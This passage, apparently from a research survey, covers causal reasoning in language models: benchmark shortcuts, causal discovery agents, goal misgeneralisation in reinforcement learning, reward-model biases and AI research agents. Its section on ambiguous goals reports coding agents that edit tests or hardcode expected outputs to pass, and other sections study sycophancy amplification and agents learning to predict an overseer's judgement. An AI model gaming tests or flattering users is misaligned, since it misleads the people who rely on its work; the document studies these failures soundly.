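The forest succeeds because the generator leaves regular patterns in its questions. A solver can answer many questions about an average treatment effect by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that scored 52.1% overall, got 87.6% of these questions right. In questions about colliders, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". CLadder questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. When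 Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on 2,000 examples, all four scores rose from 52–64% to above 80%.

The team also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the background and the graph lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered it further, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could matter more. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard-working" was shortened to "working."

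A model can get a high CLadder score without causal reasoning, but the shortcuts don't explain everything the reasoning models can do. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% without reasoning and 94.0% with it. We would expect a gain that large if the model works out the answer step by step, though a large model might also find patterns that the forest's features miss.

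GPT-5.5 can't simply be recalling the usual answer for each story either. CLadder has an "easy" set, in which the effects in most stories have a consistent direction, and a "hard" set, which systematically reverses those directions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard set.

Clarke and colleagues base their last argument on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. All the GPT models they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, which they take as a failure to generalise. But the forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the open-weight models fine-tuned on CLadder scored 59% to 72%, so patterns learned from CLadder also work on CounterBench. If the GPT models had relied on the same patterns, they should have beaten chance too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning also did equally badly, which is odd. This may be partly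 due to the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, or to the benchmark's answer key.

### Conflicting evidence in the prompt

A model may be able to work out the causal structure in a prompt and still base its answer on the order in which events are mentioned or on common knowledge. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on short stories based on chains of events. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the story mentioned the fundraiser first. GPT-4o did well when events appeared in causal order and much worse when the order was reversed, because it often took the event mentioned first as the cause. It also tended to ignore a story that contradicted common knowledge, such as one in which a stressful job eventually made somebody happier.

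When GPT-4o wrote out the whole causal graph and the researchers read the answer directly from it, both kinds of error largely disappeared. The improvement was lost when they gave the graph back to GPT-4o together with a reversed story. GPT-4o could therefore extract the structure but did not reliably use it. All three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old.

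In July 2026, Xun found a similar conflict between two kinds of data, using small transformers trained from scratch on simulated records. Each prompt contained a few records from a system, and the network had to predict *Y* after an intervention on *X*. In the 50 test systems, raising *X* raised *Y*, but a hidden confounder made them negatively correlated.

| Records in the prompt, in training and testing | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
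|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on *X* only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |

The network trained on mixed prompts had learned to use the interventions. When Xun deleted the observations from its prompts, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations did not help. For most pairs of variables in training, the correlation had the same sign as the effect, so following the correlation usually lowered the loss. Xun's networks are not general language models, so we don't know whether a commercial model would make the same mistake.

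### Learning a new system

Language models can't rely on recall to answer questions about a newly invented system. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) used such a system to test what language models learn from fine-tuning. The researchers generated a structural causal model (SCM) with yes-or-no variables and logical rules, described observations from it in text, and fine-tuned language models on the descriptions. They then tested the language models on prediction, association and intervention.

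The models learned individual mechanisms and could handle a distribution shift if their training data included some examples from the new distribution. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle scenarios with a new structure, and to apply what they had learned in one task to a related one. For example, a model might learn that *A* switches on *B* and that *B* switches on *C*, yet fail to predict what *A* does to *C*. The researchers conclude that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole system. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small transformer did generalise to new SCMs, but its training text covered tens of thousands of them, with worked answers.

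A model can also receive the data in its prompt. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave language models tables of results from interventions on systems of yes-or-no variables. The models had to write a logical rule for each variable, such as "*Y* = not *R*", without tools. A program then ran the rules on the interventions in the prompt and on new ones.

When the prompt didn't reveal the causal order, GPT-5.4 did best. Its graphs had an average F1 score of 0.89, but only 28% were exactly right. Its rules reproduced all the data in the prompt for 63% of the systems, and for 29% they also predicted the results of all the new interventions. A conventional program that proposed a graph and then searched for fitting rules reproduced the data for 99.6% of the systems and also predicted the new results for 62%. The program often failed on new interventions because more than one SCM fit the data in the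 prompt.

The models did much better when Batzoglou gave them an SCM that fitted the data. He then asked for a different SCM that also fitted, and for an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of cases, although it had found a fitting SCM by itself for only 11% of the same systems. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84% of cases and had found a fitting SCM by itself for 62%. Finding a structure was therefore harder for these models than reasoning about one they were given.

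### Code and causal discovery algorithms

A language model that can write code can run independence tests on thousands of rows, fit regressions or run the PC algorithm, instead of finding the structure by reading a table. *CausalAgent* (2026) describes a conversational system that chooses between PC and algorithms that allow for hidden confounders, based on the user's instructions and the data. It then runs the chosen algorithm and writes a report on the resulting graph.

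The arrows then come from the data and the algorithm's assumptions, but choosing the algorithm requires a causal judgement. If the agent runs PC on records of ice-cream sales and drownings, it may report an arrow between them because nobody recorded the weather. An agent that knows hot weather increases both could instead choose FCI, which allows for unrecorded common causes.

Recalled knowledge could also fill in arrows that the data leave open. PC can't determine whether a flat battery causes dim headlights or the reverse, but any current language model can. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents should be allowed to inspect data, explain assumptions and recommend methods, but not to supply arrows or constraints, because users could then no longer tell whether an arrow came from evidence or from a hallucinated mechanism. Listing every recalled arrow as an assumption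 would partly address this objection.

Results with code are already strong on some tests. The benchmark *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, July 2026) gives an agent a data table, a question and a story that implies a causal graph. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to recognise that adjusting for the recorded variables cannot remove this confounding. Other questions have no identifiable answer, and the agent should decline to give one.

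On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, including decisions about whether to answer, GPT-6 Astra was right 96.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, GPT-5.5 81.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.7%. There were only about 34 such tasks, so each counts for about 3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra had no comparable lead on numerical estimates, where the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had a typical error about as small.

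*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) compared the same agent with and without tools. The agent had to find the direct causes of an outcome by spending a limited budget on observations and experiments. All the variables had random names, so it could not answer from recall. Without tools, the agent found exactly the right causes in 17% of systems on the smallest budget and 78% on one 125 times larger. With four basic statistical tools, it did better on the smallest budget than it had on the largest one without them, because it could analyse observational data, which used little of the budget. Analysing this data worked partly because the systems had no hidden confounders.

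A separate set of tools for checking causal structure made almost no difference because the agent rarely had a well-supported conclusion to check. In systems with nonlinear effects, a single curve-fitting tool reduced the typical error, but giving the agent all sixteen tools made the error higher than it was with no tools.

Statistical tools also can't correct for an agent that misreads what an experiment measured. Changing *X* can change *Y* through a third variable, so an experimenter looking for direct causes has to hold the other variables fixed. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from experiments that did this, it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, but in only 9 when the experiments had let the other variables change. GPT-6 Astra, which held other variables fixed without being told to, found exactly the right causes in every system of one test set.

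## Shortcuts in learned goals

A shortcut can also affect what an agent tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning, if pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward in every training situation, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert player often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, repeatedly incurred penalties, and scored far worse than a random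 policy.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores highly but the developers rewarded the wrong thing. The sphere agent had a correct reward and scored badly. "Goal" here describes only what the behaviour achieves, so the definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

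### The coin and the right-hand end

The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels had varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Two causal hypotheses fit the rewards:

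- reaching the coin → reward
- reaching the right-hand end → reward

The intervention do(coin position = middle) separates them.

| Level and behaviour | Reward if the coin produces it | Reward if the end produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent reaches both | 10 | 10 |
| Coin in the middle, agent reaches only the coin | 10 | 0 |
| Coin in the middle, agent reaches only the end | 0 | 10 |

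When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still picked up many coins on the way, so counting coins can hide the failure. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy of always moving right.

At least one wrong goal besides "go right" fitted the training levels. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and the same training left them with different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it reached it.

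Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. Varying the object's position was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. When the cheese could be anywhere within a region in one corner, the agent still went to the corner unless the region was quite large.

When several goals fit the training equally well, simplicity bias and similar preferences influence which one an agent learns, but these preferences can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

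Their agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young trained agents to find one object, or two objects in successive stages, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They fitted a single score to each object, and these scores correctly predicted which object in a pair an agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agent valued the second object's other feature much less, an effect that Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. An agent's goal can therefore depend on the order of its training, which matters for language models because developers train them in several stages.

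### When the proxy really is a cause

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

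Keys, unlike the right-hand end in CoinRun, help to produce the reward, because the agent uses them to open chests and opening chests is rewarded. An extra key lets the agent open another chest when it has 3 keys and there are 10 chests, but adds nothing when it has 10 keys and there are only 3 chests. The agent had learned to value keys even when more of them would not let it open more chests. A method that removed every non-causal feature would not prevent this, because keys are a causal feature and it would keep them.

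### Copying an expert

An agent can confuse causes and effects without receiving any reward. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation, then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light perfectly predicts braking. But on the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and drives better.

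The light is an effect of braking. In the earlier hospital example, using an effect as an input became harmful when doctors changed how they chose doses. Here the network itself causes the shift by taking over from the expert.

Past actions can mislead a network in a similar way. If a driver starts or stops braking once every 100 frames, a network that always repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time, but it never starts to brake. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that compared networks with and without information about the car's recent path.

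| Network's input | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Human interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's behaviour better but drove worse, although the collision figures varied widely between runs. The usual check on held-out recordings would therefore have ranked the worse driver higher.

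To fix this, de Haan and colleagues hid random sets of inputs while training one network, so that it learned to act under every hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions. They then either tried out the resulting policies or asked the expert about situations where they disagreed most. This solved the problem with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the network encounters.

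Causal confusion still affects robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Some attribute these failures to a shift in the data instead of causal confusion, but a single failure can involve both the shift and a reliance on unstable features.

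### Learning what people prefer

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small tasks in which a reward model could learn the wrong reward. In some tasks, an agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves. If the agent in the training recordings goes straight to its destination and stops there, calm water predicts success. The reward model can then learn to reward calm water, which an agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

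Chen and colleagues reduced this confusion by choosing the comparisons expected to be most informative. In a task with lava, the average score rose from 8.70 to 17.65, but the statistical evidence was modest because each method had only five runs. More comparisons alone may not be enough. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this confusion persisted in reward models even with large numbers of comparisons.

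Two common shortcuts in reward models for language models are favoring longer answers and favoring answers that agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to the prompt. It uses only questions for which the reward model prefers the correct answer without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion doesn't change which answer is correct, so any change in preference is a failure. The paper lists sycophancy among the biases its methods have not solved.

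Training on a biased reward can amplify the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. A common training objective raises the reward while penalising changes from the original model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 20% of the original answers endorse a user's false claim, and these answers receive 1 more unit of reward than the rest. Their share rises to 40% if β = 1 and to 65% if β = 0.5.

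*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing biases one at a time can fail because reward models rely on several correlated features, and optimisation can shift to those that remain. The paper cites two methods that reduced length bias but lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which separates causal from non-causal features, substantially reduced sensitivity to length and sycophancy. On that paper's mathematics problems, the ordinary reward models penalised long answers, so the direction of a shortcut can depend on the data.

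A language model that exploits these errors earns a high reward, so its problem is a badly specified reward, even if the reward model made the errors because it had learned a shortcut. If the human judges really preferred flattering answers, the reward model learned their preferences correctly.

### Ambiguous goals in language models

Passing tests and writing a correct program normally go together. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates them by changing tests to contradict the task. For example, if the correct output is 4, a changed test may require 5. An honest agent should report the conflict, but *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that agents commonly edit the tests or write the expected outputs directly into the program.

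This behaviour fits the goal of passing the tests better than the goal of doing the task. It could be goal misgeneralisation, but if the developers rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, the agents learned to do what they were rewarded for. We can't tell which explanation is right from the benchmark results without knowing how the agents were trained.

The training data may also be ambiguous. Developers assemble it from separate collections, each meant to teach a certain behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can learn to respond to incidental features of those collections. It traces many such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to specific patterns in the data.

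Even the examples in a prompt can fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. In each, the model asked for the values before calculating the answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

### Causal knowledge does not choose the goal

An agent could know every rule of CoinRun, including that only the coin produces points, and still have the goal of reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, it would earn as much as an agent trying to reach the coin. More accurate knowledge of the obstacles would make both agents better at the game, but neither goal would earn more reward than the other.

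Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. If developers intend one of these goals, and the other would lead to very different behaviour outside training, a training method that can produce any agent that performs optimally in training may produce one that pursues the unintended goal. They also point out that Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't show that an agent's goal is the one the developers intended.

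This result shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Real training methods don't select at random among all the optimal agents, and Brown and Young's experiments suggest that the selection follows patterns researchers can learn to predict.

The same ambiguity arises when developers train an agent to report whether a program is correct. Suppose an engineer supplies the labels and makes no mistakes on the training programs. The agent could learn to report the truth, or to report what the engineer would conclude. These reports differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Developers can't add those programs to the training data because they don't have the correct labels. The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues proved that any agent that performs optimally in that case must predict the engineer's judgements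 instead of reporting its own honest view.

The experiments don't separate knowledge from goals as cleanly as the theory does. The sphere agent's input included its past rewards, which indicated that it was going wrong, but this doesn't show that it understood them. In CoinRun, the agent may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second network to decide when an expert should take over. When this network received the game screen as input, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently because it had to rely on other clues, such as ledges. The CoinRun agent's failure may therefore involve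 missing knowledge as well as a wrong goal.

### How well the remedies work

**More varied training.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines how often training levels need to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If scores range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. In three maze tasks, agents given ordinary training learned the intended goal only once distinguishing levels made up about 1% of the total in one task and about 10% in the other two.

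Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative to ordinary training repeatedly selects levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Levels that expose a wrong goal should then appear more often. In the task where cheese was usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When given the exact best possible scores, the most flexible method worked in all three tasks at every non-zero percentage tested. But when the researchers estimated those scores from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. These methods also need correct rewards in the levels that expose a wrong goal, and some way to find or create such levels.

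Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. Their algorithm then produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. The agent could either pursue both or ask a human to choose between them.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
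| Pursues both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward chosen by a human | 71.70% |

One answer from a human was enough to settle the ambiguity, but only because the intended reward was one of the two options. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it harder for others to find out how reliably it would produce the right option in more complex tasks. For language models, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes the related approach of defining several proxies for the intended goal and testing the model on proxies that were not used in training.

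Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. This improved its results, even with few requests, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. If an agent doesn't represent the coin, moving the coin need not make it uncertain. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as asking when an anomaly detector found the scene unusual.

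**Feedback from a language model.** In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the records of an agent looking for cheese in the corner of a maze. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training could not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. They then had it compare pairs of runs in which the cheese could be anywhere, trained a reward model on these comparisons, and used the reward model to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

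The agent then did better with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten training region sizes tested. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place during training. GPT-4 could recognise the ambiguity, but the agent's remaining training was in mazes where both goals still led to the same square.

Anthropic tested whether earlier training could determine what a language model learns from ambiguous examples. It first trained two copies of a model on descriptions that attributed the same cheese preferences to different values, affordability for one copy and pro-American values for the other. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed those preferences and were consistent with either value. Each copy generalised to the value in its own description.

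## Reliability in automated scientific research

An AI research system can reach a correct result for the wrong reason, just as an agent can earn full reward while pursuing the wrong goal. How much this matters depends on how people check the result. One laboratory test can expose a wrong idea about a protein, but a wrong causal claim drawn from existing records can look exactly like a correct one.

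### Calculations with checkable answers

How a model found an answer matters less if anyone can verify it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, with numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, for under $3 each on average, and 46 without web search. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. With web search, the only problem it missed was an inverse problem that gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it.

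A model can reach the correct final number through unsound steps. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded each part of its physics problems separately. With tools, four of the five models completed more of the problems that changed the theoretical conditions of a published result, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted.

Verifying a calculation also doesn't test whether its starting assumptions describe the world. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists do concrete calculations only late in their work, after building a theory and choosing a question to ask about it. In their experience, agents are not yet good at choosing these questions.

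### Proposals that a laboratory tests

When a laboratory tests a model's proposal, the experiment supplies the intervention. Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to a target, and each design has an independent 10% chance of binding. A laboratory would have to test 22 designs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

For this purpose, it makes little difference whether the model understands binding or follows correlations among known proteins. But a successful test doesn't show that the model's explanation is right, or that the protein would work as a drug. Tests on a computer are a poor substitute for laboratory tests. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about the protein model GPT-4b micro, scores on computer tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether improvements carry over to real use.

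Testing can also become a bottleneck if agents propose ideas faster than laboratories can try them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. A backlog of untested ideas would make it more tempting to answer causal questions from existing data.

### An estimate with the wrong sign

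Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 workers, half of whom took a training course. The course raises yearly earnings by $2,000 for everyone who takes it, but most of those who enrolled had low earnings beforehand.

| Past earnings | Trained workers | Their average earnings now | Untrained workers | Their average earnings now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | $12,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| High | 100 | $32,000 | 400 | $30,000 |
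| All | 500 | $16,000 | 500 | $26,000 |

If the agent regresses current earnings on training alone, with *T* = 1 for trained workers, it gets

earnings = 26,000 − 10,000*T*.

The course appears to cost each worker $10,000 a year. If the agent also includes past earnings, with *H* = 1 for high, it gets

earnings = 10,000 + 2,000*T* + 20,000*H*,

which has the right effect. The sign was wrong because high earners make up 20% of the trained group and 80% of the untrained group. This difference contributes 20,000 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −12,000 to the simple comparison, which outweighs the true effect of 2,000.

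Adjustment works here because past earnings are the only confounder and the records are accurate. If the records instead put 10% of both course-takers and other workers in the wrong earnings group, adjusting for the recorded group gives an effect of about −$3,600, which still has the wrong sign.

A similar reversal occurs in real data. In a job-training experiment that the economist Robert LaLonde made famous, training raised yearly earnings by an average of $1,794. If researchers replace the experiment's control group with people from national surveys, training appears to lower yearly earnings by $8,498 or $15,205, depending on the survey.

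In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recover the true effect from the survey comparisons. The model might have memorised the figure of $1,794, so they renamed the columns and changed the outcomes to give a different true effect. When the model wrote its own analysis code, its errors were often larger than the experimental effect. It did better when it had to follow a fixed workflow of statistical tools and checks, with a median error of 19% for one survey and 52% for the other. For the harder survey, the estimate passed a review step in only one of the samples.

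The workflow checks that people's estimated chance of receiving the treatment lies between 10% and 90%, so that there are similar treated and untreated people to compare. This check can't detect a confounder that is missing or badly recorded. In the example with errors in the records, the estimated chance of training is 74% in one recorded group and 26% in the other, so the data pass the check even though the estimated effect of training has the wrong sign.

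An agent can also choose the right comparison but calculate it incorrectly. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) therefore scores the causal strategy separately from the numerical estimate.

### Answers that ignore the data

An agent may answer a research question without relying on the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about measurements from single cells, such as which gene identifies a type of cell. The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without them.

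Zhang and Li then edited the data files so that the evidence was either missing or pointed to another answer. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed this but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". When the evidence pointed to another answer, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs. In just 41% of cases, they answered the original question correctly and responded to both kinds of edit.

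Most of the runs that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict between the data and established biology, although a scientist might reasonably distrust data for that reason. Prior knowledge seems to have been an important reason these runs kept their answer. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes throughout the question and the data, which left the questions answerable, unlike some placeholder-name tests of language models. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they could analyse the data when they couldn't rely on recall.

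### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

In cell biology, researchers can compare a model's predictions with the results of real interventions, in which they raise or suppress a gene's activity and measure how thousands of other genes respond. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on predicting these responses, including five foundation models pretrained on data from millions of cells.

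One dataset contained the results of activating 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits. For comparison, an additive baseline predicted

*ŷ* = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control),

where each *y* is a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale. If the activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after activating gene A and 5.5 after activating gene B, the prediction for both together is 6.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

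The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The team found 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000. None of the deep-learning models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

The researchers also tested the models described as able to predict the effects of changing genes that were not changed in the training experiments. None consistently beat a linear model or even the average result over the training experiments. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction regardless of which gene the experimenters had changed.

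The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on a separate set of perturbation experiments. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell measurements helped only slightly. This is consistent with the limits on what observational data can determine, although all four datasets came from cancer cell lines.

Part of the dispute over these models concerns how to score them. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with a baseline that predicts no change, a linear gene-network model and an earlier deep-learning model. A no-change baseline is easy to beat if many interventions have similar effects. Suppose that changing almost any gene raises the activity of a stress gene by either 1.8 or 2.2 units, depending on which gene is changed. A model that always predicts 2 then removes 99% of the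 baseline's squared error without distinguishing between interventions.

*Systema* found that simple averages of this kind performed about as well as three established deep-learning models across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline did better than the leading deep-learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

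Other researchers have found metrics on which foundation models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open. It recommends choosing a metric that suits the intended use. For example, a laboratory picking ten genes for an experiment needs a good ranking and could use a model that gets the effect sizes wrong.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

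A research agent may also have to decide which interventions to make. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and bioreactors, whose output had fallen. An agent had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. It passed if its fix recovered at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes was mostly right. For four of the twelve models, the table gives the share of systems in which the model reached each stage in its first run.

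| Model | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of the systems where confounding had reversed the sign of the correlation. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. When the question stated which comparison or decision to make, the best agents were right 94% of the time.

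A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra's average of 53%, but could not explain the causes well. Correlations can therefore be useful for choosing what to test, provided that the conclusion comes from an experiment.

An AI agent can find a working fix without correctly diagnosing the fault. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, simulated networks of 20 invented genes, each with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Agents ran experiments, gave a diagnosis and then proposed an intervention to restore the network's healthy traits. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing a gene further along the causal chain can compensate for a fault without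 correcting it.

Lack of evidence does not explain most of the wrong diagnoses. In 53 of the 60 networks in the full study, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. When the first observations also fitted other faults that experiments could rule out, the agents ran an experiment that ruled out at least one of them in 91% of sessions. Only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis.

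Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the same experimental records to find out where the reasoning failed. When they also supplied two possible faults and the results expected from each, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without the expected results, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they had difficulty working out what results to expect from each fault.

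Agents can also predict well without finding an explanation that answers further questions, just as networks learned to predict orbits without recovering Newton's law. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 research problems from six fields, scoring their predictions and how many scientific questions their proposed mechanisms could answer.

| | Predictions | Scientific questions |
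|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

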